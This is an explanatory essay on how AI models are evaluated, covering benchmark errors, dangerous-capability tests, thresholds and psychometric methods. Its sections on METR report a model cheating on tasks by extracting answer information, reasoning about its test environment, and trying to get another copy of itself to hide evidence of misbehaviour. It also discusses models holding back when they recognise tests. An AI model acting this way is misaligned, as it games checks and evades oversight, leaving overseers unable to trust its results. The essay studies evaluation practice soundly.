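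Small technical changes can affect rankings near the top. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the language models that grade three of its tests and updated the tasks and grading of a fourth. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. That gain is small compared with the gap between a leading model and a cheap one, but larger than the gap between first and second place in version 5.

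The changes also make trends hard to interpret. In version 4.3, the best open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5 the gap was 12 points, and the weights of the best open-weights contender, Kimi K3.1 Pro, hadn't been released yet. The best model whose weights had been released was 26 points behind. The Chinese technology site IT之家 suggests in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that private questions had removed points that developers gained by optimising for public ones.

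This explanation doesn't fit the details very well. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leader most on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, where the gap is 31 points, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it is 29. Neither test is private. The tests, the weights and the models had all changed since version 4.3, so the totals can't show how much each change contributed.

Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time, which puts models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. According to IT之家, it draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI infers the difficulty of benchmarks from models' overlapping results. Scores from neighbouring versions of an index can also be compared fairly safely if little has changed between them. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 was leading the Intelligence Index with 65, according to PYMNTS's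 *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The only change Artificial Analysis lists between the October launch and version 5.0.1 is better grading of one physics test, so most of the seven-point rise in the top score is probably real.

### Errors in the tests

Real benchmarks also contain impossible items like those in the reversal example. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects that human reviewers had screened. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

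OpenAI looked where it expected to find faults, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 it didn't check may contain more. Faulty tests matter little for a model that solves 30% of the problems. But a model that solves 80% fails 100 of them, and faulty tests could explain up to 82 of those failures. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the official fix can pass a test that would reject a different but equally good fix, so the highest scores may partly reflect memory.

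SWE-bench Pro is newer and harder, but OpenAI judged about 30% of its 731 public problems to be flawed. If all of these were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 70%, and Opus 4.5's score of 55.4% in Claude Code would be nearly four fifths of that. The true maximum is probably higher, since a flawed test can also be too lenient. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so an outside audit would be more credible.

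Mathematics benchmarks have errors too. Epoch AI corrected 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its own set of very hard questions, and published a new version in June 2026. Older and easier tests seem to have fewer errors. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 6.5% for MMLU and 5% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the auditors looked for different faults and chose their samples differently. But errors are plausibly more common in hard benchmarks, because few people can check the answers.

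Nobody knows how common such faults are across all benchmarks. The broadest survey of the criticism is *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorts their complaints into nine groups. Some complaints are technical, such as poor documentation and contaminated data. Others concern incentives, including commercial pressure to top the rankings and developers gaming the results.

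Eriksson and colleagues started from one well-known critique and followed its references and the papers that cite it, keeping only works that mainly discuss the limitations of benchmarks. This is a sensible way to find out what can go wrong, but not how often. They conclude that benchmarks should meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the models they test. The EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help identify models with systemic risks, so a faulty benchmark could affect a developer's legal duties as well as its marketing.

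### Contamination, saturation and narrow samples

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test items or close copies of them. The usual remedy is to keep the items or the answers private. Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index based on private material from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.

Outsiders can't check secret questions for errors, and most of FrontierMath was private when it needed all those corrections. An evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet also has to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them. The closed environment of NIST's AITE programme avoids this, but not every developer will hand over its best model.

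Another remedy is to keep writing new questions. Islam and colleagues automated this with a system called FLAME, in which one language model writes multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters and another checks them. Experts found errors in 3% of a random sample of machine learning questions and none in two sets on finance, though a single PhD student checked the finance questions. The model that wrote the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model that checked them, Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the twelve models tested, which could have given them an advantage.

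A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, for this reason in June 2026, and removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, in September. Adding new tasks solves the problem, but the new scores can't be compared with older ones.

Evaluators can also make an old test harder by removing the easy items. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and the Intelligence Index uses 40 of them, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Astra scored 72% on the 40 at the launch of version 5. If it also solves all of the other 30, its score on the full test is 84%. The smaller set separates the best models more clearly, but each question counts for 2.5 points, so Astra's three-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol amounts to about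 one question. Removing questions that models can solve also raises the share of any faulty ones, because models are more likely to fail those. For the same reason, OpenAI looked for flaws among the problems that models failed.

The third objection is that benchmarks sample a subject too thinly to show what a model is good at. Islam and colleagues make this complaint about several well-known tests, and label every FLAME question with the competency it covers. Even a simple breakdown can help, as HLE-Diamond shows. Opus 5.5 scores 68% and Astra 64%, but both get 78% of the reasoning questions right. The whole difference comes from the knowledge questions, where Opus 5.5 scores 58% and Astra 50%. Publishing results for every item would be more useful still, because other people could then drop faulty questions, choose their own weights and calculate margins of error. Publishing the questions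 too would make contamination more likely, but evaluators can keep them private and release only whether each answer was right, with a topic label.

### What an average can support

Within one version of an index, a large gap is good evidence that one model is better than another over the kinds of task it covers. Opus 5.5 scores 58 against 32 for the best released open-weights models, and it would still lead them under most reasonable changes to how the index weights its components, but its one-point lead over Astra might disappear with a different grader. The score also depends on the effort setting. At low effort, which limits how much the model reasons before it answers, Opus 5.5 scores 35, just below the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at full effort.

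The number has no meaning on its own. A score of 58 doesn't mean that a model can do 58% of office work or is good enough for any particular job. It also doesn't show the most the model could do with a better harness and more attempts.

If one model beats another on every test in a suite, it also has the higher average however the tests are weighted. But this rarely settles which model is best. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, six different models each lead at least one of the nine tests, so the overall ranking partly reflects what Artificial Analysis considers important.

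Buyers can replace those weights with their own. The company with the billing software has no use for research physics, so it could start with FrontierCode 2.0. Opus 5.5 leads that test with 46%, and three other models score 42%. One of those three, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $0.96 per task across the whole index, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5. The company could reasonably shortlist Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra and try them on its own bug reports.

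## The most a model can be brought to do: dangerous-capability evaluations

A buyer wants to know how well a model usually works, while people who defend computer networks worry about the most that a skilled and determined attacker could get out of it. Attackers can remove safeguards, build a better harness and retry after every failure, so neither an average score nor a pass mark is enough to establish that maximum. Dangerous-capability evaluators, who often call their tests "evals", try to find it before an attacker does.

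Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made the case for dangerous-capability evaluations in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The group of 21 came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit organisations. They argued that general-purpose models pick up harmful skills nobody intended, and listed nine to test for, including breaking into computers, helping people acquire weapons, and manipulation. They defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

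Shevlane and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that explains much of what the school does. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. Evaluators who follow this rule measure only what a model could do for people who tried to misuse it, so they don't have to estimate how many would try.

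In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind put the programme into practice in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, cybersecurity and two other areas, and found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities, a reassuring result that developers can no longer count on.

### From a path to harm to a decision

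Evaluators start by describing a path to harm, called a threat model. It specifies who the attacker is, what they can already do, what they want, and where an AI model could help. For example, a small criminal gang might want to take over a company's network but lack the expertise for some of the steps.

If every step on the path is necessary, a model that can't supply a missing step can't get the gang to the end, so evaluators can concentrate on the hardest steps. But Shevlane and colleagues point out that an attacker may get a missing skill from other people or another AI system, so a model that is weak at one step isn't necessarily safe.

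Next, evaluators choose tasks that represent the steps. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods: automated tests, probing by experts, and uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. LAB-Bench, an automated test of biology research skills, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions. Evaluators can run such a test on every new model, but it doesn't capture how a real user asks, fails and asks again. Uplift trials do, but they take months.

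Evaluators then elicit the model's best performance, often with the safeguards off. They change the prompts and tools, and may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on similar tasks.

The result is compared with a capability threshold, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as a level of performance that triggers specific protective measures. Depending on the result, a developer may pause training, restrict who can use the model, add safeguards or release it as planned. Shevlane and colleagues recommend repeating the process during training and after release, since people find new uses for models and developers keep updating them.

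### One success and ten failures

A single genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but Burden and colleagues consider it a major limitation of the approach that repeated failure doesn't prove the model can't.

Part of the problem is arithmetic. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds 5% of the time, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes a hundred has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may not get a hundred attempts, because failures can alert the defenders, but those who can practise on a copy of the target lose nothing by failing.

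More trials can put a tighter limit on the success rate. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 failures in a row, just as the billing company needed 299 successes from its assistant. But those failures would only be evidence about the model with that harness, those prompts and that budget, and someone with a better harness might succeed on the first day. More trials can't rule that out, so evaluators who claim that a model lacks a capability also have to argue that nobody is likely to elicit much more than they did.

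Successes need checking too, because the model may have exploited a fault in the test, or the test may be much easier than the real task.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

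The average of 22 out of 32 steps hides the most important part of this result, which is that the model took control of the whole network in three of its ten attempts. Ten attempts are far too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. That would be a serious weakness in a ranking, but it hardly matters here, because one success is enough to show that the model can do it.

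The same evaluation shows that failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computing that came first. A month later the institute tested a newer version. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, though that rise could be chance. It also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so any conclusion from the first failure that the model lacked the capability would have been out of date within weeks.

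Neither simulation had active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The Decoder reports that the institute is building harder simulations with active defences.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

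A model can't do laboratory work itself, so the main worry about biological weapons is that it could help someone without training do what normally takes an expert. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory with a randomised controlled trial, the design that medical researchers use for new drugs.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals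 but no instructions, and the assessors didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). On this measure the models made no detectable difference.

So few people finished, however, that the trial could have detected only a large effect. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps at a higher rate than the internet group. This is a fairly consistent sign of a modest benefit, but it comes from an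 analysis that the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished.

The novices had trouble getting good help from the models, which often gave wrong answers when a task required specific materials or sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source. The trial measured what novices managed to elicit rather than the most the models could do. That is the right measure for this path to harm, because the feared attacker is a novice, but it would not be for a trained biologist. What a typical student achieves also may not show what the most gifted of a thousand would.

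Evidence from trials like this also arrives slowly. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had replaced the models. Burden and colleagues place randomised trials in a separate school that studies AI's impact in the real world. It had the fewest papers in their survey, probably because experiments with people are slow, hard to organise and subject to ethical constraints.

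### METR's time horizon

Many tests in this school serve a single purpose, so nobody can compare their results. Burden and colleagues call the methods ad hoc and subjective. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a common unit, the time a human expert needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

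They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the researchers took the average time of those who succeeded (a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts). They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted this curve to the results:

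p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the time horizon. The formula gives 50% when t equals h. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and a β of 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 67% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

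A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often misread as the time a model can work alone, though models usually finish much faster than people. The horizon marks an even chance of success across tasks of that length, but the chance varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is much shorter if a model has to succeed 80% of the time.

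Human time is an imprecise measure of a task's length because it depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some bugs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. A model with an eight-hour horizon can therefore do work that takes a capable newcomer a day but might take an experienced employee only a morning.

To elicit a model's capabilities, METR first tries out harnesses and settings on a small set of tasks, then runs the model on a separate, larger set. This makes the evaluators less likely to tune the harness to the test itself. Human reviewers also look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating.

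That last check can determine the whole result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some runs, the model extracted information it wasn't supposed to have about the expected answer.

| How METR scores runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
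| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement, and it also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Counting a run in which the model cheated as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do and may not have been able to do. Counting the run as a failure may understate the maximum, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Leaving such runs out removes several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

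METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so this dangerous-capability evaluation depended on evidence from the benchmark school.

### How developers turn results into levels

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected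 systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AISI's simulations could not have established this because they had no significant defences.

Two days later OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, and the company restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools. Reaching the top level triggered safeguards but did not prevent a release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with security. A company that had validated a bug-fixing assistant built on Astra would have to include those interruptions in its tests.

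Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend as much on how the developer worded the threshold as on what the model can do. If a developer sets a threshold for help with novel biological weapons, for example, a model that made it much easier to copy a known weapon would stay below that threshold, however dangerous the model was.

Whether a model is judged safe also depends on who bears the burden of proof. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tries to turn developers' policies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into measurable criteria. It finds that most policies require the model's help to be "material", which the paper interprets as both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Under that rule, a model will usually pass a small trial, because small trials rarely produce significant results.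 The models of mid-2025 would have passed the laboratory trial. But the trial's range extends to a 2.6-fold increase, so an evaluator who wanted a large increase ruled out might well keep the safeguards on. OpenAI took this second approach in its August announcement.

Thresholds also need a baseline, and developers use different ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists human performance, the state of the world at some earlier time, the company's previous model and competitors' models. The company's previous model is the riskiest choice. Suppose a developer accepts any model that adds no more than 20% to what an attacker could do with its predecessor. After five releases, attackers could do about 2.5 times as much, even though no release exceeded the limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable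 risks seem normal. It also objects that many cyber thresholds don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A fixed baseline, such as what people can do without any AI, avoids this drift, and uplift trials like the laboratory one measure it.

Developers set these thresholds themselves and decide when a model has crossed them, which is a conflict of interest. OpenAI's decision about Astra is some evidence that the ratings are meaningful, since the company gave its own product the worst rating even though this put it at some disadvantage. It is weaker evidence about ratings that don't disadvantage the developer.

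### Under-elicitation

Evaluators under-elicit when they fail to bring out everything a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues give an example from 2022, when researchers discovered that GPT-3, which had already been public for many months, did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Any evaluation before that discovery would have underestimated the model.

Budgets have the same effect. In AISI's network simulation, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with more tokens. The institute therefore measured what the model could do for a certain amount of money, and a government with a larger budget could get more out of it.

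The best response is to leave a safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous once it can do a certain task, the developer sets its threshold for action at an easier one. Shevlane and colleagues recommend tests that cover a wide range of difficulty, so that evaluators can see a model approaching the dangerous level before it gets there. The margin has to cover better harnesses, larger budgets and updates to the model between evaluations. Nobody knows how to calculate the right size. The Cooling Tower result suggests that a month of progress can use up a small margin, but a very large one would heavily restrict models that pose little danger.

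### Models that recognise tests

Under-elicitation is harder to fix if the model contributes to it. A model that can tell it is being tested might hold back on purpose, which would make its failures even weaker evidence of what it can do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) cites a warning from OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

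METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found these reports partly reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches such clumsy misconduct, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power.

The argument is reasonable for a model that misbehaves openly, but it gets weaker as models improve. A later model with a clean record might be better behaved or just better at hiding its misbehaviour, and METR acknowledges that such a model would worry it more. It adds that an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle the question, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another non-profit, is more confident about current models. He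 told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that when they game a task, they aren't pursuing any goal beyond it.

One partial remedy is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. This works only while that reasoning remains honest, which is why METR praises OpenAI for not training its models to make their reasoning look better. Another is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Both remedies help more with propensity than with capability, because a model that never attempts something in ordinary use may still be able to do it.

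### Outside testers and what they can publish

Outside testers can catch what a developer missed or preferred not to look for, if they have enough access and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send prompts and read the answers, and they receive little information about the model. At the highest, they can examine its weights and receive comprehensive information about it. The level of access limits how much capability testers can elicit, since those who can only send prompts usually can't fine-tune a model or switch off its filters. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is.

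To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning and advice on setting up OpenAI's harness, though OpenAI had a right to review the report. Some testers get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with Astra but got four, and it reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR notes that, under a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, 20 days are often necessary. Failing to find a dangerous capability in four days is weak evidence that the model lacks it, for the same reason that ten failed attempts are.

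Readers usually can't check an evaluation, because evaluators have good reasons to keep the details secret. According to Shevlane and colleagues, detailed results can reveal that some kind of attack is possible, test questions can be used to train a dangerous model, and good elicitation techniques work just as well for criminals. Publishing the tests would also make contamination more likely.

Keeping these tests secret also makes poor ones hard to detect. If a developer reports that its model failed a private test, outsiders can't tell whether the test was hard, the evaluators tried hard enough, or the harness was broken. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell one another when a model crosses certain high thresholds, without sharing detailed results. That would warn other developers safely, but it wouldn't help anyone judge a report that a model hadn't crossed those thresholds.

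## Abilities inferred from patterns of scores: psychometric and cognitive methods

The results of acceptance tests and rankings apply mainly to the tasks that were tested. Researchers in the psychometric school try to go further by using scores to estimate the underlying constructs, such as abilities, that produce them.

Suppose two coding models each fix 60% of a set of bugs. One fails mostly on bugs that require knowledge of an unusual programming library, and the other on bugs that require a long chain of logic. A company that uses only common libraries should expect the first model to do better. To find this difference, an evaluator has to look at which bugs each model failed to fix and what those bugs have in common.

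Psychologists developed these methods to measure personality and cognitive abilities in people. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review attempts to apply them to language models. They use "construct" only for a systematic pattern in a model's answers, and don't claim that the pattern reflects a human-like mental state. An evaluator can therefore estimate a model's reasoning ability without taking a position on whether it understands anything.

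### Checking what a test measures

A test of "mathematical reasoning" may mostly measure reading or memory. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Convergent validity means that results on different tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that they agree more with each other than with results on tests of other constructs. If models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also do well on another, but do just as well on geography trivia, the evaluator has evidence of a general skill at benchmarks but not of a separate mathematical ability.

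Many benchmarks have problems even before these checks are applied. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Many were meant to measure concepts such as reasoning or harmlessness but lacked a clear, agreed definition of them. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Unlike the European Commission's survey of published criticism, this review examined the benchmarks themselves, so it gives some idea of how common the faults are. But it covers only academic work, and private commercial tests may be better or worse.

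### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is the school's main statistical tool. It estimates how able each model is and how difficult each item is at the same time. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model gets an item right is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. METR's time horizon comes from a curve of the same kind, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

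With a = 1.5, a model with an ability of 1 has about an 82% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The table compares this model with a slightly weaker one.

| Item difficulty (b) | Model with θ = 1 | Model with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| 0 | 82% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 32% |
| 2 | 18% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.5% |

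Items whose difficulty is far from a model's ability are of little use for measuring it. On 100 items of difficulty 1, the two models should get about 50 and 32 right, a clear gap. On 100 items of difficulty 4, each would probably get one right or none. Statisticians measure an item's contribution as a²P(1 − P), called its information. For the model with an ability of 1, a single item of difficulty 1 provides as much information as 23 items of difficulty 4. This is why adding more questions of the same difficulty barely improves a saturated benchmark. An evaluator can save effort by giving each model items close to its ability, as some computerised exams do for people.

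For multiple-choice questions, Kearns uses a three-parameter version that adds a guessing rate, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options, c is 25%, and the 18% chance on the item of difficulty 2 becomes 39%.

The evaluator doesn't know the abilities or difficulties in advance and has to estimate them from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. A computer searches for the values that make this table most probable. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. A common solution is to set the mean of the tested models' abilities to zero and the standard deviation to one. But if the evaluator then adds stronger models to the study, an old model's score can fall even though the model hasn't changed.

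### How NIST and Epoch AI use the method

NIST's AI 800-3 applies a close relative of IRT, called a generalised linear mixed model, to the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. The simplest version of such a model is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

This is the two-parameter formula with *a* fixed at 1. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats each AI model's ability as fixed but the item difficulties as random draws from a larger population of similar items. NIST can therefore distinguish an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its expected accuracy on new questions of the same kind. The expected accuracy has a wider margin of error because it also reflects chance in which questions the designers wrote.

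Epoch AI applies IRT to whole benchmarks instead of single items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers fit S-shaped curves to overall scores to estimate one ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. This allows comparisons between models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. If one model has been tested only on an old, easy benchmark and another only on a new, hard one, the results of models tested on both show how much harder the new one is. The units are arbitrary, so GPT-5's score of 150 is meaningful only relative to other models' scores.

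The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a rival method, object that this scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the pool, and that both change every few months. Epoch AI can keep the units stable by fixing the scores of a few models, but adding a batch of coding benchmarks can still change the order, because some models are better at coding and others at mathematics. The index is therefore better for following overall progress than for choosing between two similar models for a particular job.

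### Whether models have one general ability

A single number works well only if one ability explains most of the differences between models. Factor analysis is a way to find out. The evaluator starts with the correlations between benchmark scores and looks for a small number of hidden factors that could have produced them. Kearns gives the basic model as:

x = Lf + e

In the factor model x = Lf + e, x is the list of one model's benchmark scores and f is a shorter list of its factor values. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each benchmark, and e is the part of the scores the factors don't explain, such as the effect of an odd answer format. If a single factor affects two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When one factor can't account for the correlations, the evaluator adds another.

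Researchers have found different numbers of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in the results of 29 models and named them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance in scores. Epoch AI found two components.

The ADeLe Team blame these conflicting results on changing populations of models and on narrow sets of benchmarks. If every model in a study can write grammatical sentences, that ability causes no differences in their scores, and factor analysis can't detect it. The team also consider it inconsistent to say both that models have only one to three abilities and that their performance is "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at similar ones. But the factors describe only the main ways in which the models in a study differ, not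 every ability a model has, so the two claims don't contradict each other.

Nobody has established what the general factor is. It might be a general ability, like the one many psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It might also be a side effect of scale. Larger models tend to be better at everything, so their scores on different tests would correlate, just as reading scores correlate with shoe size among pupils aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train on much of the same web text, and a developer that collects more and cleaner text will probably improve its model's mathematics, law and history together.

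If the factor is a general ability, a model's good results in tested subjects are evidence that it will do well in untested ones. If the factor comes from shared training data, that prediction could fail for a model trained on very different data.

Kearns tried to separate ability from scale with his structured capabilities model. He used the results of 4,395 AI models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the task groups. In the structured model, an AI model's size affects its abilities, which in turn affect its scores along an S-shaped curve. The three largest factors in this model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, so no single factor dominated.

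Kearns's results only weakly support his conclusion that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. He also fitted a version that had the S-shaped curve but no information about size, and its factors split almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than the information about size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size did improve two standard measures of fit that penalize complexity, but correcting for it reduced the average correlation between groups of tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation could still be due to scale, because the correction used each model's number of parameters and ignored the amount of training data.

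Kearns also tested how well each method predicts. He hid one group of tasks at a time and predicted the scores of the top fifth of models from those of the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for an earlier method that doesn't allow for measurement error. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and one group of tasks, about sequences of events, accounts for about 70% of it. Predictions from the number of parameters alone were much worse, with an error of 3.56, so patterns of scores contain useful information beyond a model's size.

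Analysing leaderboards is unlikely to settle the question, because model size, training data and ability usually increase together. Training models of the same size on different data would be more convincing, but it is expensive.

### Rating what each task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) decide in advance which abilities matter instead of looking for hidden factors. They then rate how much of each ability every task requires. They call this method ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

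They wrote rubrics for 18 demands. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five concern branches of knowledge. The other two are volume, which increases with the time a competent person would need, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared before. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with examples.

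One illustration is a famous psychological test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for the marble. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess, such as 75% for a question with four options.

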